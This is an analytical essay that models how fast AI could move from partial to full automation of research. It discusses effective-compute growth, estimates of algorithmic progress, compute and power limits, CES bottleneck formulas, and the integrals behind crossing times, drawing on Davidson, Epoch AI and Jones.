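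The formula for effective compute can accommodate GPT-5. If a model is better than its predecessor but took fewer operations to train, the software multiplier must have risen by more than physical compute fell. But this makes the multiplier whatever number balances the equation, and a forecaster who tracks only the size of the largest training runs will see no growth even as AI improves. Developers can also get better answers from a trained model by running it for longer. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thinks this could cut the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs.

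A company's total compute is a useful check on the trend in training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is growth of roughly 4x (0.6 OOMs) a year, only a little slower than the trend in training runs. Total compute is also arguably more relevant, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to media reports cited by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of this kind for five of the top developers.

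### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

The estimate of algorithmic progress is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes a 2026 guide to the subject by Anson Ho, titled "The least understood driver of AI progress". Researchers can count the operations in a training run, but they can only infer an algorithm's efficiency, by finding models from different years that perform equally well and working out how much less compute the later one used. The estimate depends on how they measure performance and which models they compare.

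The usual figure of 3x a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* fitted a statistical model to results from language models published between 2012 and 2023, and found that the compute needed to predict text to a given accuracy halved about every eight months. This measurement is fairly clean but narrow, because it doesn't capture the later training that teaches a model to reason through problems or use tools, the source of much recent progress.

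Estimates for broader abilities are higher and far less certain. One central estimate is about 6x a year, with a range from 1x (no progress) to 50x (more than 1.5 OOMs a year). The uncertainty is large because few models have both a public compute figure and comparable scores on the same tests, and because improvements in training data will look like improvements in algorithms.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimates, 16x to 60x per year. These describe how fast the compute needed to match an *existing* capability falls after a developer first reaches it. Later developers know the capability is possible, can copy published methods, and can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. None of these advantages helps a frontier developer build something new, so combining 16x or 60x with the growth of the largest training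 runs would overstate the baseline. Catch-up progress is a better guide to how quickly a capability spreads to smaller developers.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) investigates which inventions produced the gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which earlier work had estimated at 22,000-fold. Removing important innovations from small models one at a time accounted for less than a 10-fold gain, and innovations taken from the literature added less than another factor of ten. The paper finds that most of the missing gain depends on scale. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, beats the older LSTM design by a margin that grows with compute, so its advantage barely shows in experiments on small models. Allowing for this, the paper accounts for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold.

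This matters for the baseline because the formula treats software and compute as separate factors. Suppose a new design's advantage over the old one doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If training compute grows at 0.7 OOMs a year, the advantage grows at 0.7 × 0.3, or about 0.2 OOMs a year, *even if nobody invents anything else*. A researcher comparing old and new models would record that growth as algorithmic progress, but it would stop when compute stopped growing. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* had already mentioned one side of this effect, that some advances save more compute in large runs than in small ones, as a reason why progress towards full automation might be faster than progress on image tests.

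The 3x figure seems the best central estimate, mainly because it has the most direct evidence. It also comes from a period when AI gave researchers little help, as a baseline should. By May 2026, AI systems were writing over 80% of the approved code at Anthropic, according to the company's own figures, cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). A measurement of algorithmic progress taken in 2026 may therefore already include some of the speed-up that the forecaster plans to add later.

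With training compute growing 5x a year, the time needed to cross a 4-OOM gap depends a good deal on the estimate of algorithmic progress. It would take 3.4 years at 3x a year and 2.7 years at 6x. At the ends of the wide range, it would take 5.7 years at 1x and 1.7 years at 50x.

### What could slow the baseline

All of those times assume that training compute keeps growing at 5x a year, and there are several reasons to doubt that it will.

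Money is one limit on growth in effective compute. AI capital spending will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI. The large cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70% a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw down savings, borrow or find new investors to keep spending at that level.

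Leading developers can also increase their compute for a while by taking a larger share of existing capacity. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. In an illustration from an Epoch AI article, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20%, and their compute grows a third faster than the world's. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's, and sustaining 4x growth a year would require the world to more than double its AI spending every year. According to the article, this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

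That would be Davidson's chip-share ceiling in practice, though it applies to companies, not to single runs. A company at the ceiling could still enlarge its biggest run by taking chips from experiments or from serving customers, but this would slow its research or reduce its revenue.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and might only reflect a pause between chip generations. The 2.5x growth also depends on rising spending, since it is almost exactly the result of spending 70% more while performance per dollar improves by 49%.

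Power may limit individual runs at around the same time. Epoch AI earlier forecast that data-centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts would likely be possible by 2030 and could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If the largest run grows 5x a year from Grok 4 in mid-2025, it would pass the top of that range in about 2029. Spreading a run over several sites could raise the maximum to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which would take about one more year to reach. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This is 3.3x a year, slower than the 5x growth assumed above for the largest run.

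Two other sources of growth could weaken around the same time. Training runs have been getting about 1.4x longer each year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that they could last a full year, which it treats as the practical maximum, by around 2029. Chan and colleagues say that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028, although developers are using more synthetic data.

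Epoch AI says it doesn't expect progress to stop in 2029, because companies that stop raising their spending still add to their stock of chips each year, and the chips still improve. A slowdown would lower baseline growth partway through the transition from partial to full automation, much as the chip-share ceiling does in Davidson's version.

The table below shows the size of the effect for a crossing that starts with two years of growth at the recent rate. In the milder slowdown, training compute then grows 2.5x a year, in line with chip sales. In the more severe one, budgets for the largest run stop growing, so training compute grows only through the 49% improvement in hardware. Algorithms improve 3x a year throughout.

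| Width | Recent speed continues | Compute growth falls to 2.5x | Budgets stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 0.9 years | 0.9 years | 0.9 years |
| 2 OOMs | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 4 OOMs | 3.4 years | 3.9 years | 4.5 years |
| 8 OOMs | 6.8 years | 8.5 years | 10.7 years |

If the gap is narrow, AI would cross it before the limits took effect, so the slowdown would cause no delay. For a 4-OOM gap, even the severe case adds only about a year, because algorithmic progress continues to raise effective compute by nearly half an OOM per year.

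The result depends mostly on that last assumption. If algorithms improved only as fast as Davidson assumed, at 0.13 OOMs a year, crossing a 4-OOM gap would take 9.6 years in the severe case, longer than his original eight. Some of the measured progress in algorithms probably does depend on growing compute, as the transformer result suggests, and that part would fade as compute growth slowed, which is when the baseline relies on it most.

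## How much partial automation speeds up research

Baseline growth leaves out AI's own contribution to research. By the start of the gap, AI can already do a fifth of the world's cognitive tasks, and some of those tasks are part of AI research. How much this helps depends mostly on the tasks that AI can't yet do. If AI can do half of all research tasks, Davidson estimates that research input would be two to eight times as high. (Research input is the amount of research work that people and AI get through in a year, relative to what the same people would do alone.)

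### The two bounds

Suppose a group of researchers spreads its time evenly over many equally important tasks, and AI then becomes able to do a share x of them.

For the lower bound, the researchers all move to the remaining tasks and AI keeps pace with them. If x is one half, each remaining task gets twice as much human time, AI does twice as much of every other task as people used to, and the group gets through twice as much research. In general, people who used to cover all the tasks now cover only a fraction 1 − x of them, so

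lower bound = 1 / (1 − x)

Keeping pace is harder than just replacing people, because AI has to match their output per task after they have concentrated on fewer tasks. In this example, that is double their original output per task.

AI could also do far more than keep pace, since a developer can run many copies of it. The value of the extra work depends on how well more of one task makes up for too little of another. Economists often represent this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, and the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* has three of them, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. If r(j) is the amount of work on task j, and the tasks run from 0 to 1, then in its simplest form

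research input = [∫ r(j)^ρ dj]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ describes how easily tasks substitute for one another. With ρ = 1, the function adds up the work, so enough effort on one task could make up for doing none of another. With ρ below zero, every task is essential, and the tasks that get the least work hold back the total. These bottlenecks get worse as ρ becomes more negative.

To derive the upper bound, let people originally do one unit of each task, so that research input starts at 1. After they move, each of their remaining tasks gets 1/(1 − x) units. If AI does a units of each automated task,

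research input = [x × a^ρ + (1 − x) × (1/(1 − x))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Because ρ is negative, a^ρ shrinks towards zero as the amount of AI work grows without limit. That leaves

upper bound = [(1 − x)^(1 − ρ)]^(1/ρ) = (1 − x)^(1/ρ − 1)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent −3 and the upper bound 1/(1 − x)³.

| Share of research tasks AI performs | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
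| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 40% | 1.67 | 4.63 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |
| 90% | 10 | 1,000 |

Getting close to the upper bound takes a lot of AI labour. At 50% automation, research input rises 4.6-fold if AI does ten times as much of each of its tasks as people do of each of theirs, and 6.6-fold if AI does a hundred times as much.

Davidson expects AI labour to be abundant, at least late in the transition from partial to full automation. He assumes that after wake-up, the share of the world's computing power used to run AI for software research will rise quickly to about 20%. On his central assumptions, by the time anyone trains human-level AI, the world could run around 10 trillion copies of it, while only tens of thousands of people work on software for the most advanced AI systems. The exception is again a world where human-level AI is easy to train (requiring less than about 10²⁸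 2020-FLOP) and there are too few chips to run many copies.

### Why the last human tasks matter so much

Each time the share of tasks left to people halves, the lower bound on research input doubles and the upper bound rises eightfold. Going from 98% to 99% automation therefore multiplies research input by as much as going from 0% to 50%, even though it automates only another 1% of research tasks rather than 50%.

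Suppose a project takes a year, with six months of programming and six months of deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the programming instantaneous, the project still takes six months, so it goes only twice as fast. If the programmers then join the people doing the other work, and doubling the number of people halves the time, the project takes three months, a quarter of the original time. Speeding it up further would require AI to do some of that other work too.

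This example corresponds to ρ = −1, for which the upper bound is 1/(1 − x)². Davidson's value of −0.5 gives an eightfold speedup rather than a fourfold one, because extra work on the automated tasks makes up for more of the shortage of work on the other tasks. For instance, a lab with unlimited programming could try ten versions of an idea when nobody has time to work out which is best.

The same thing can happen in a whole economy. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) shows that automating some steps of a complex task increases demand for people to do the others. A shortage of workers then limits growth until machines can do the entire task.

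In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) compares making machines better at the research tasks they already do with having them take over more tasks. He uses ρ = −1 and assumes that a third of research spending already goes on machines and other non-labour inputs. If all of those inputs became infinitely productive, research would progress 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of them, because the rest were things like telescopes, centrifuges and buildings, research would progress 1.44 times as fast.

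Taking over human tasks helps much more. Jones finds that if the machines were infinitely productive and also took over 25% of the tasks people do now, progress could be up to 4 times as fast. At 90%, it could be 225 times as fast. (Both figures are 2.25 times what the formula 1/(1 − x)² gives, because he also includes the improvement in existing machines.) With these assumptions, AI would have to take over about half of human research tasks to speed up progress tenfold, no matter how good it is at them.

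### The evidence for ρ

Davidson calls his evidence about the strength of these bottlenecks only "weakly-relevant". The most direct evidence comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which Jones summarizes in his later paper. They fitted a function like the one above to hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Their estimates of ρ seemed to be negative in every field, with a median of about −1. But they studied how research output varied with the people involved, not the machines, so the result applies to AI only if AI's work combines with human work in a similar way.

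As a rough test, Jones also suggests asking whether progress exploded when an important research task became vastly easier. He estimates that inverting the matrix for a single large regression would take him a lifetime by hand, and his computer does it in a minute. Economics has not sped up by nearly as much. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, has likewise done little by itself to speed up drug design as a whole. Both examples suggest strong bottlenecks, though we can't tell from them whether the value is −0.5 or −1.

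Other estimates use the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is related to ρ by ρ = 1 − 1/σ. *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder To Find?* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2022) estimates that the elasticity between research equipment and research labour is 0.7 to 0.8, based on US data from 1968 to 2019. If the same elasticity applied to tasks, ρ would be between −0.43 and −0.25, and bottlenecks would be weaker than Davidson assumes.

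*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026; this is Charles Jones, not the Jones cited earlier) gives a reason to expect stronger bottlenecks. When machines get cheaper, firms also give them new tasks, which makes equipment and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. The elasticity between tasks should therefore be lower than the elasticity between equipment and labour, which literature surveys usually put at around 0.5 for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti use 0.5 for tasks, equivalent to ρ = −1.

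The paper also looks at the share of US business income that goes to computers. This share peaked at about 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace the other things businesses need, its share should have risen. The paper is very preliminary and this evidence comes from the wider economy, but it does cover a case where one input became extremely abundant.

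The upper bound depends heavily on which value is right:

| Share of research tasks AI performs | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.56 | 1.95 | 3.05 |
| 50% | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 75% | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |

A value between −1 and −0.5 seems best supported. Choosing −1 or −0.5 makes little difference at the start of the gap, but at 75% automation it changes the upper bound by a factor of four. Most of these estimates come from fairly ordinary changes in the mix of inputs. Nobody has observed research after one kind of labour becomes a million times more plentiful, and the elasticity may not stay constant over such a large change.

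### When research runs ahead of the economy

In these formulas, x is the share of *research* tasks, which may differ from the share of the economy's tasks used to define the crossing. Davidson thinks AI research may be somewhat easier to automate than the average job. In his example, AI may already have automated 40% of research tasks by the time it can readily automate 20% of tasks in the economy.

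At the start of the gap between partial and full automation, when AI has automated 20% of research tasks, research input is 1.25 to 1.95 times as high as it would be without AI. With 40% automated, it is 1.67 to 4.63 times as high.

The head start could also matter near full automation. If the gap is 4 OOMs and each OOM of effective compute adds the same amount to the automated share, each adds 20 percentage points. If research stayed 1 OOM ahead, AI could do every research task when it could do only 80% of the tasks in the economy. Researchers' limited time would then no longer hold back progress over the last OOM.

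AI developers may also start using AI sooner than other companies. Davidson expects shorter delays in adopting it for AI research and chip production because neither deals directly with the public. Both therefore face fewer regulations and fewer customers who distrust AI.

The research share is difficult to measure, but it may be easier to measure than the share for the whole economy. Jones suggests using benchmarks such as PaperBench, which breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately. In the original 2025 study, the best AI system completed 21% of them. That figure predates the models of 2026, and replicating a paper doesn't involve deciding what to study. Human work could therefore remain a serious bottleneck even if an AI system scored high.

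### If AI does the work worse or frees little time

The true speedup could be below the lower bound, because a company can profit from replacing people with AI that is cheaper but worse at the job. Suppose AI takes over half of all research tasks and does only as much of each as people used to, while the people who did them move to the other half and get more of each done. With ρ = −0.5, research input rises by 37% instead of doubling. If AI does only half as much of each task as people used to, research input falls by about 11%. A company might still accept this if it saved enough on salaries.

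In Jones's model, a lab has a fixed research budget and uses AI for a task once AI does more of it per dollar than people can. If AI only just meets that condition, automating every research task would leave progress per dollar unchanged. Jones and Tonetti make a similar point about past automation. If firms switch to a machine exactly when it costs the same as a worker, the switch doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, because machines improve faster than people.

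Automation may also save people less time than the automated tasks used to take, because they have to check the AI's work. Suppose AI does half the tasks, but checking its work takes half as long as doing those tasks used to. People then have only 75% of their time for the other tasks, which reduces the lower bound on the speedup from 2 to 1.5 and the upper bound from 8 to 6. If checking time grows with the amount of AI work, the speedup can't reach even 6.

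Davidson replies to the first problem in the notes to the Open Philanthropy edition of his summary. AI has automated a task only if its output on that task at least matches what people would produce, so tasks that AI does badly shouldn't count towards x. By the same logic, checking AI's work is a task that people still have to do. The formula still works under this definition, but x is harder to estimate. Counting the tasks that companies find it profitable to give to AI could overstate x.

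The formulas also assume that people can move to other tasks immediately. If they couldn't move at all, AI that only matched their old output would bring no gain, and unlimited AI labour at 50% automation would raise research input fourfold instead of eightfold. In a reply to a critic, Davidson agrees that instant reallocation is unrealistic and that including delays would slow the move from partial to full automation. But he expects delays to matter less in AI research than in the wider economy. A programmer whose coding assistant automates part of the job can spend more time on the rest, whereas a lorry driver whose whole job disappears may need years to find and learn other work.

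The objection is strongest early in the transition to full automation, when AI is only just good enough to use and a gain of less than 1.25 is quite plausible. Later, AI should be cheaper and developers should be able to run many more copies, so output on the automated tasks is likely to be well above the human level, though checking it all could still be difficult.

### Which parts of growth AI can speed up

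Extra research speeds up only some sources of growth in effective compute. It helps software most directly, because a developer can use a better algorithm in the next training run without building anything.

It also improves FLOP per dollar through chip research, but more slowly. A new chip design may require manufacturers to upgrade their factories or build new ones, and Davidson's full model includes a delay for this.

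AI increases spending on training runs mainly by making the economy grow faster. In Davidson's example, economic growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, which adds 4 percentage points, or less than 0.02 OOMs, to the annual growth of spending on the largest run. AI might have a larger effect by helping chip factories produce more or by speeding up their construction, even if the rest of the economy hardly changed. Developers can devote a larger share of the world's chips to one run without better research if they choose to and have the money.

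Doubling the speed of research raises the growth rate of effective compute by only about half, because it doubles the contributions from software and hardware but not from spending. In the newer data on baseline growth, software contributes about 0.48 OOMs a year, hardware 0.17 and spending 0.54. Doubling the first two raises the total from about 1.2 to 1.8 OOMs a year. With much larger research speed-ups, software and hardware dominate the total.

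AI's help multiplies the effect of human investment. If investment doubles the people and equipment in chip research, and AI doubles what they achieve, research input rises fourfold. These multiples describe the immediate effect, before further discoveries become harder to find. According to the notes to the Open Philanthropy edition, the multiples could significantly overstate the speed of research when the gap is wide.

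### Ceilings set by capital

The upper bound becomes infinite when AI can do every task, which can't be right because some research tasks need equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's full model therefore reserves a fixed share of tasks for capital (machines and equipment). His "wild guess" is that with unlimited human-level AI but no additional capital, hardware research would progress about 100 times as fast and GDP would rise about sixfold. For software research, computing power for experiments takes the place of capital.

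In the CES function, such a ceiling arises when capital does a share k of the tasks and AI does unlimited amounts of everything else. Output then can't exceed k^(1/ρ) times its original level. The exponent is smaller in magnitude than before because automation frees people to move to the remaining tasks but doesn't free any equipment. With ρ = −0.5, a ceiling of 100 for hardware research corresponds to capital doing 10% of the tasks, and a ceiling of 6 for the economy corresponds to about 41%.

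These shares are worked back from Davidson's two guesses using the simple formula, so they aren't his own inputs. But they allow a rough calculation of how much fixed capital lowers the upper bound before AI can do everything:

| Share of cognitive tasks AI performs | No capital tasks | Hardware research | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.95 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 8 | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| 75% | 64 | 22 | 4.3 |
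| 90% | 1,000 | 61 | 5.5 |
| 100% | unlimited | 100 | 6 |

For hardware research, the limit makes little difference until most cognitive tasks are automated. It affects GDP much sooner, which is another reason to expect only modest help from faster economic growth. Jones similarly expects very capable AI to have its largest effects in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where almost all the work is thinking, and smaller effects in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work.

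The ceilings would rise if people built more equipment, and a faster-growing economy would give them more money to do so. But new laboratories and factories take years to build. If going from partial to full automation took only a year, researchers would have to rely mostly on the equipment they had at the start.

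## Calculating the crossing time when growth accelerates

The crossing speeds up as it proceeds because AI helps with research. With a gap of 4 OOMs and baseline growth of 1 OOM a year, the crossing takes four years if AI doesn't help. It takes 1.6 years if AI only keeps pace with people on the tasks it can do, and about six months if AI labour is unlimited and bottlenecks are as mild as Davidson assumes.

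These calculations assume that research progress is proportional to research input. If people and AI do twice as much research in a year, their research adds twice as many OOMs to effective compute. Over long periods this assumption overestimates progress because discoveries get harder to make, so the crossing times calculated with acceleration are probably too short.

### Adding up small pieces of the gap

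When the speed changes smoothly, adding up the times for small pieces of the gap gives

T = ∫ dx / v(x), from x = 0 to x = W

where x is the distance covered so far in OOMs, v(x) is the speed there in OOMs a year, and W is the width of the gap.

This example divides a gap of 4 OOMs into four equal pieces. It assumes a baseline of 1 OOM a year and the lower-bound speed-up, so the speed is the baseline divided by the share of tasks left to people. Halfway through the first OOM, AI can do 30% of tasks, leaving 70% to people. Effective compute then grows at 1/0.7, or 1.43, OOMs a year. At that speed, the first OOM takes 0.7 years.

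| Share of tasks AI can do | Left to people at the midpoint | Speed (OOMs a year) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 70% | 1.43 | 0.7 years |
| 40% to 60% | 50% | 2 | 0.5 years |
| 60% to 80% | 30% | 3.33 | 0.3 years |
| 80% to 100% | 10% | 10 | 0.1 years |
| Total | | | 1.6 years |

(The midpoint speeds happen to give the exact answer here, because the time per OOM falls in a straight line. A stronger speed-up would need more pieces.)

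The correct average speed is the harmonic mean of the four speeds, which is the total distance divided by the total time, or 2.5 OOMs a year. The ordinary average is 4.2 OOMs a year, and dividing 4 OOMs by that gives less than a year, which is too short. Using finer pieces makes this error worse. Speed grows without limit as people run out of tasks, so the last piece raises the ordinary average until the estimated crossing time approaches zero.

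The same issue comes up in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to their scenario *AI 2027*. They estimate how many years each step in AI's research ability would take if only people worked on software and training compute didn't increase. They then divide by a multiplier for AI's help, which rises during the step. One step goes from AI that is as good as the best human researchers, but faster, to AI that is vastly better than they are. Their median estimate for this step is 19 human-only years, the multiplier rises from 25 to 250, and their simulation gives 0.3 years. Dividing 19 by the ordinary average of 25 and 250 would give only 0.14 years. If the multiplier instead grows by the same factor over each equal portion of the step's work, its harmonic mean is 64, and dividing 19 by 64 gives 0.3 years.

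*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the same integral to examine whether AI capability could grow without limit in a finite time. The answer depends on whether the integral stays finite over an infinite distance. The automation gap is only a few OOMs wide, and its crossing time is finite under all the speed-ups considered here, even those that become infinite at the end of the gap.

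### Davidson's toy model

The notes to the Open Philanthropy edition of Davidson's summary contain a version simple enough to solve by hand. Progress runs along a line from 1 to 0, where the position x corresponds to the share of tasks left to people. Without help from AI, the speed is one unit a second, so the final fraction f of the line takes f seconds. With AI's help, the speed is 1/x, and the same stretch takes

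∫ x dx, from 0 to f = f²/2 seconds

Dividing f by f²/2 gives 2/f, which is how many times faster the crossing goes with AI's help. Crossing the whole line (f = 1) is 2 times faster. The speedup is 2.5 times if the crossing starts when AI can do 20% of tasks (f = 0.8), and 4 times if it starts at 50% (f = 0.5). Later starts give larger speedups because they leave out the early part of the line, where AI hardly helps.

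Davidson found the same ratio of about 2.5 when he simulated the crossing with and without automation, and he called the results "strikingly similar". The agreement is probably partly luck. His simulation lets AI do much more than keep pace with people, which makes the crossing shorter than in the toy model, but it also includes diminishing returns and delays that make it longer.

### Stronger and weaker speed-ups

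The toy model is one case of a more general formula. Let u be the share of tasks left to people and b the baseline speed, and suppose that

v = b / u^k

The exponent k sets how strongly the speed responds to automation. Davidson's lower and upper bounds on research input correspond to k = 1 and k = 3.

If the automated share rises in a straight line, u falls from 0.8 to 0 over the W OOMs of the gap, so each small step dx equals W/0.8 times the fall in u. The integral becomes

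T = (W / b) × (1 / 0.8) × ∫ u^k du, from 0 to 0.8

T = (W / b) × 0.8^k / (k + 1)

The first factor, W/b, is the time at constant speed. The rest is below 1 and depends only on k and the starting share. It is 0.40 for k = 1, the reciprocal of Davidson's 2.5. It is 0.21 for k = 2, the upper bound if bottlenecks are as strong as Jones assumes, and 0.13 for k = 3.

| Width | Baseline (OOMs a year) | Constant speed | k = 1 | k = 3 |
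|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 0.5 | 4 years | 1.6 years | 0.5 years |
| 4 OOMs | 0.5 | 8 years | 3.2 years | 1.0 years |
| 8 OOMs | 0.5 | 16 years | 6.4 years | 2.0 years |
| 2 OOMs | 1 | 2 years | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 4 OOMs | 1 | 4 years | 1.6 years | 0.5 years |
| 8 OOMs | 1 | 8 years | 3.2 years | 1.0 years |

The rows at 1 OOM a year fit recent data better. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also notes that compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson's model predicted. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a higher speed of 30x a year, or about 1.5 OOMs, which includes improvements made after a model's initial training. If that speed stayed constant, a million-fold increase in effective compute would take just over four years. For a gap that wide, k = 1 would cut the time to 1.6 years and k = 3 to about six months.

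Changing k from 1 to 3 divides the crossing time by about three, a larger effect than halving the gap or doubling the baseline. But k could also be well below 1, because extra researchers, human or artificial, may achieve little without more computing power for their experiments. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, allows for this in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In its model, automation multiplies the labour for each remaining task by 1/u, but research output rises only with labour raised to a power between about 0.1 and 0.35. Using that power as k multiplies the crossing time by 0.89 to 0.69, so AI's help would shorten a 4-OOM crossing from four years to between 2.7 and 3.6.

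There is an easy mistake to make with the baseline. In the formula, b is the speed with no help from AI, but at the start of the gap AI already does 20% of the tasks. The actual speed there is 1.25 times b if k is 1, and 1.95 times b if k is 3. A forecaster who measures growth at that moment, treats it as the baseline and then applies the full speed-up counts some of AI's help twice. If the measured starting speed is v₀, the correct formula is simpler:

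T = (W / v₀) / (k + 1)

The factors are then 0.50 and 0.25 instead of 0.40 and 0.13. For k = 3, the mistake would roughly halve the calculated crossing time.

### Why the start of the crossing takes so long

The formula also implies that the final fraction g of the gap takes a fraction g^(k+1) of the crossing time. With k = 1, the first half of the gap takes 75% of the time and the last quarter takes about 6%. With k = 3, the first half takes about 94%.

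*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar pattern with a different model. The model covers a later period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and measures progress on an index of capability. Gan sets the whole period at 18 months, following a scenario from the AI Futures Project. The first half of the index takes about 15 of those months. Better AI makes research ten times as productive over the period, which by itself would put 76% of the time in the first half. Growth in computing power raises that share to 83%.

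The choice of starting point is therefore very important. The table below varies only that choice. In every row, each OOM of effective compute adds 20 percentage points to the automated share, and the baseline growth rate is 1 OOM a year.

| Share of tasks AI can do at the start | Constant speed | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 years | 2.3 years | 12 months |
| 20% | 4 years | 1.6 years | 6 months |
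| 50% | 2.5 years | 0.6 years | 4 weeks |

With k = 3, the crossing takes about thirteen times as long if it starts at 5% instead of 50%. If two forecasters expect the same events but choose different starting points, one could report a crossing time of a year and the other a month.

The end point hardly matters by comparison. Stopping at 90% instead of 100% shortens the crossing by nine days for k = 1 and by about an hour for k = 3. The k = 3 result is a good reason not to take the formula literally near the end.

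A head start for AI research works like a later starting point. If research stays 1 OOM ahead of the wider economy and speed-ups are limited to tenfold, the k = 1 crossing takes 1.0 years instead of 1.6, and the k = 3 crossing takes a little over five months instead of about eight. Without the limit, the last OOM would take zero time because research would already be fully automated.

### If only software speeds up

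So far, AI's help has multiplied all growth in effective compute, including spending on chips. A more realistic version lets it speed up only part of that growth. If s is the part of the baseline that AI speeds up,

v = b × (1 − s + s / u^k)

If software provides half of baseline growth and nothing else accelerates, then under the formula a 25-fold speed-up in software makes total growth 13 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland similarly attribute about half of recent progress to training compute, and conclude that a large speed-up in software speeds up overall progress by about half as much.

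With s = 0.5, the factor rises from 0.40 to 0.53 for k = 1 and from 0.13 to 0.20 for k = 3.

| Width | Baseline (OOMs a year) | Constant speed | k = 1, software only | k = 3, software only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 0.5 | 4 years | 2.1 years | 0.8 years |
| 4 OOMs | 0.5 | 8 years | 4.2 years | 1.6 years |
| 8 OOMs | 0.5 | 16 years | 8.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 2 OOMs | 1 | 2 years | 1.1 years | 0.4 years |
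| 4 OOMs | 1 | 4 years | 2.1 years | 0.8 years |
| 8 OOMs | 1 | 8 years | 4.2 years | 1.6 years |

When k is 1, keeping half of the growth from accelerating adds only a third to the crossing time, because the slower growth in hardware and spending matters little once software is improving quickly.

But software then has to provide most of the increase in effective compute. In the k = 3 case with 4 OOMs and a baseline of 1 OOM a year, hardware and spending add only 0.4 OOMs in the 0.8 years the crossing takes. Software has to provide the other 3.6, roughly a 4,000-fold gain in efficiency in under ten months. People would need more than seven years to achieve this at the baseline pace. With k = 1, software provides 2.9 OOMs in 2.1 years, which would take people almost six. The short crossing therefore depends on software being able to improve this much without a matching increase in computing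 power.

The value of s is uncertain. In Epoch AI's data, software accounts for about 40% of baseline growth, or 55% with hardware research included. Software accounts for most of the progress in most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, but these simulations already include AI's help.

| Part of the baseline that AI speeds up | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 40% | 0.57 | 0.23 |
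| 50% | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.13 |

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, use a single average speed for the same problem. He assumes that AI doubles the growth of software and of FLOP per dollar, to 0.8 and 0.2 OOMs a year, while growth in spending falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The total is 1.3 OOMs a year, so a 3.5-OOM gap takes 2.7 years to cross. Replacing the fixed doubling with the toy model's k = 1 speed-up shortens this to 2.1 years, because the harmonic mean of that speed-up is 2.5, compared with 2 in the slides.

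### Limits on the speed-up

For k = 3, the last of 4 OOMs takes less than a day. Nobody could train a new model in that time, so the speed-up must stop growing at some point. Ord gives a general reason to expect this. AI improves AI by repeatedly finding an improvement, building it into a new system and putting that system to work, and Ord thinks each cycle is very unlikely to become arbitrarily short. If each cycle multiplies capability by a fixed amount and can't take less than some minimum time, growth settles at a constant rate. For instance, if a cycle adds half an OOM and takes at least a month, effective compute can't grow faster than 6 OOMs a year.

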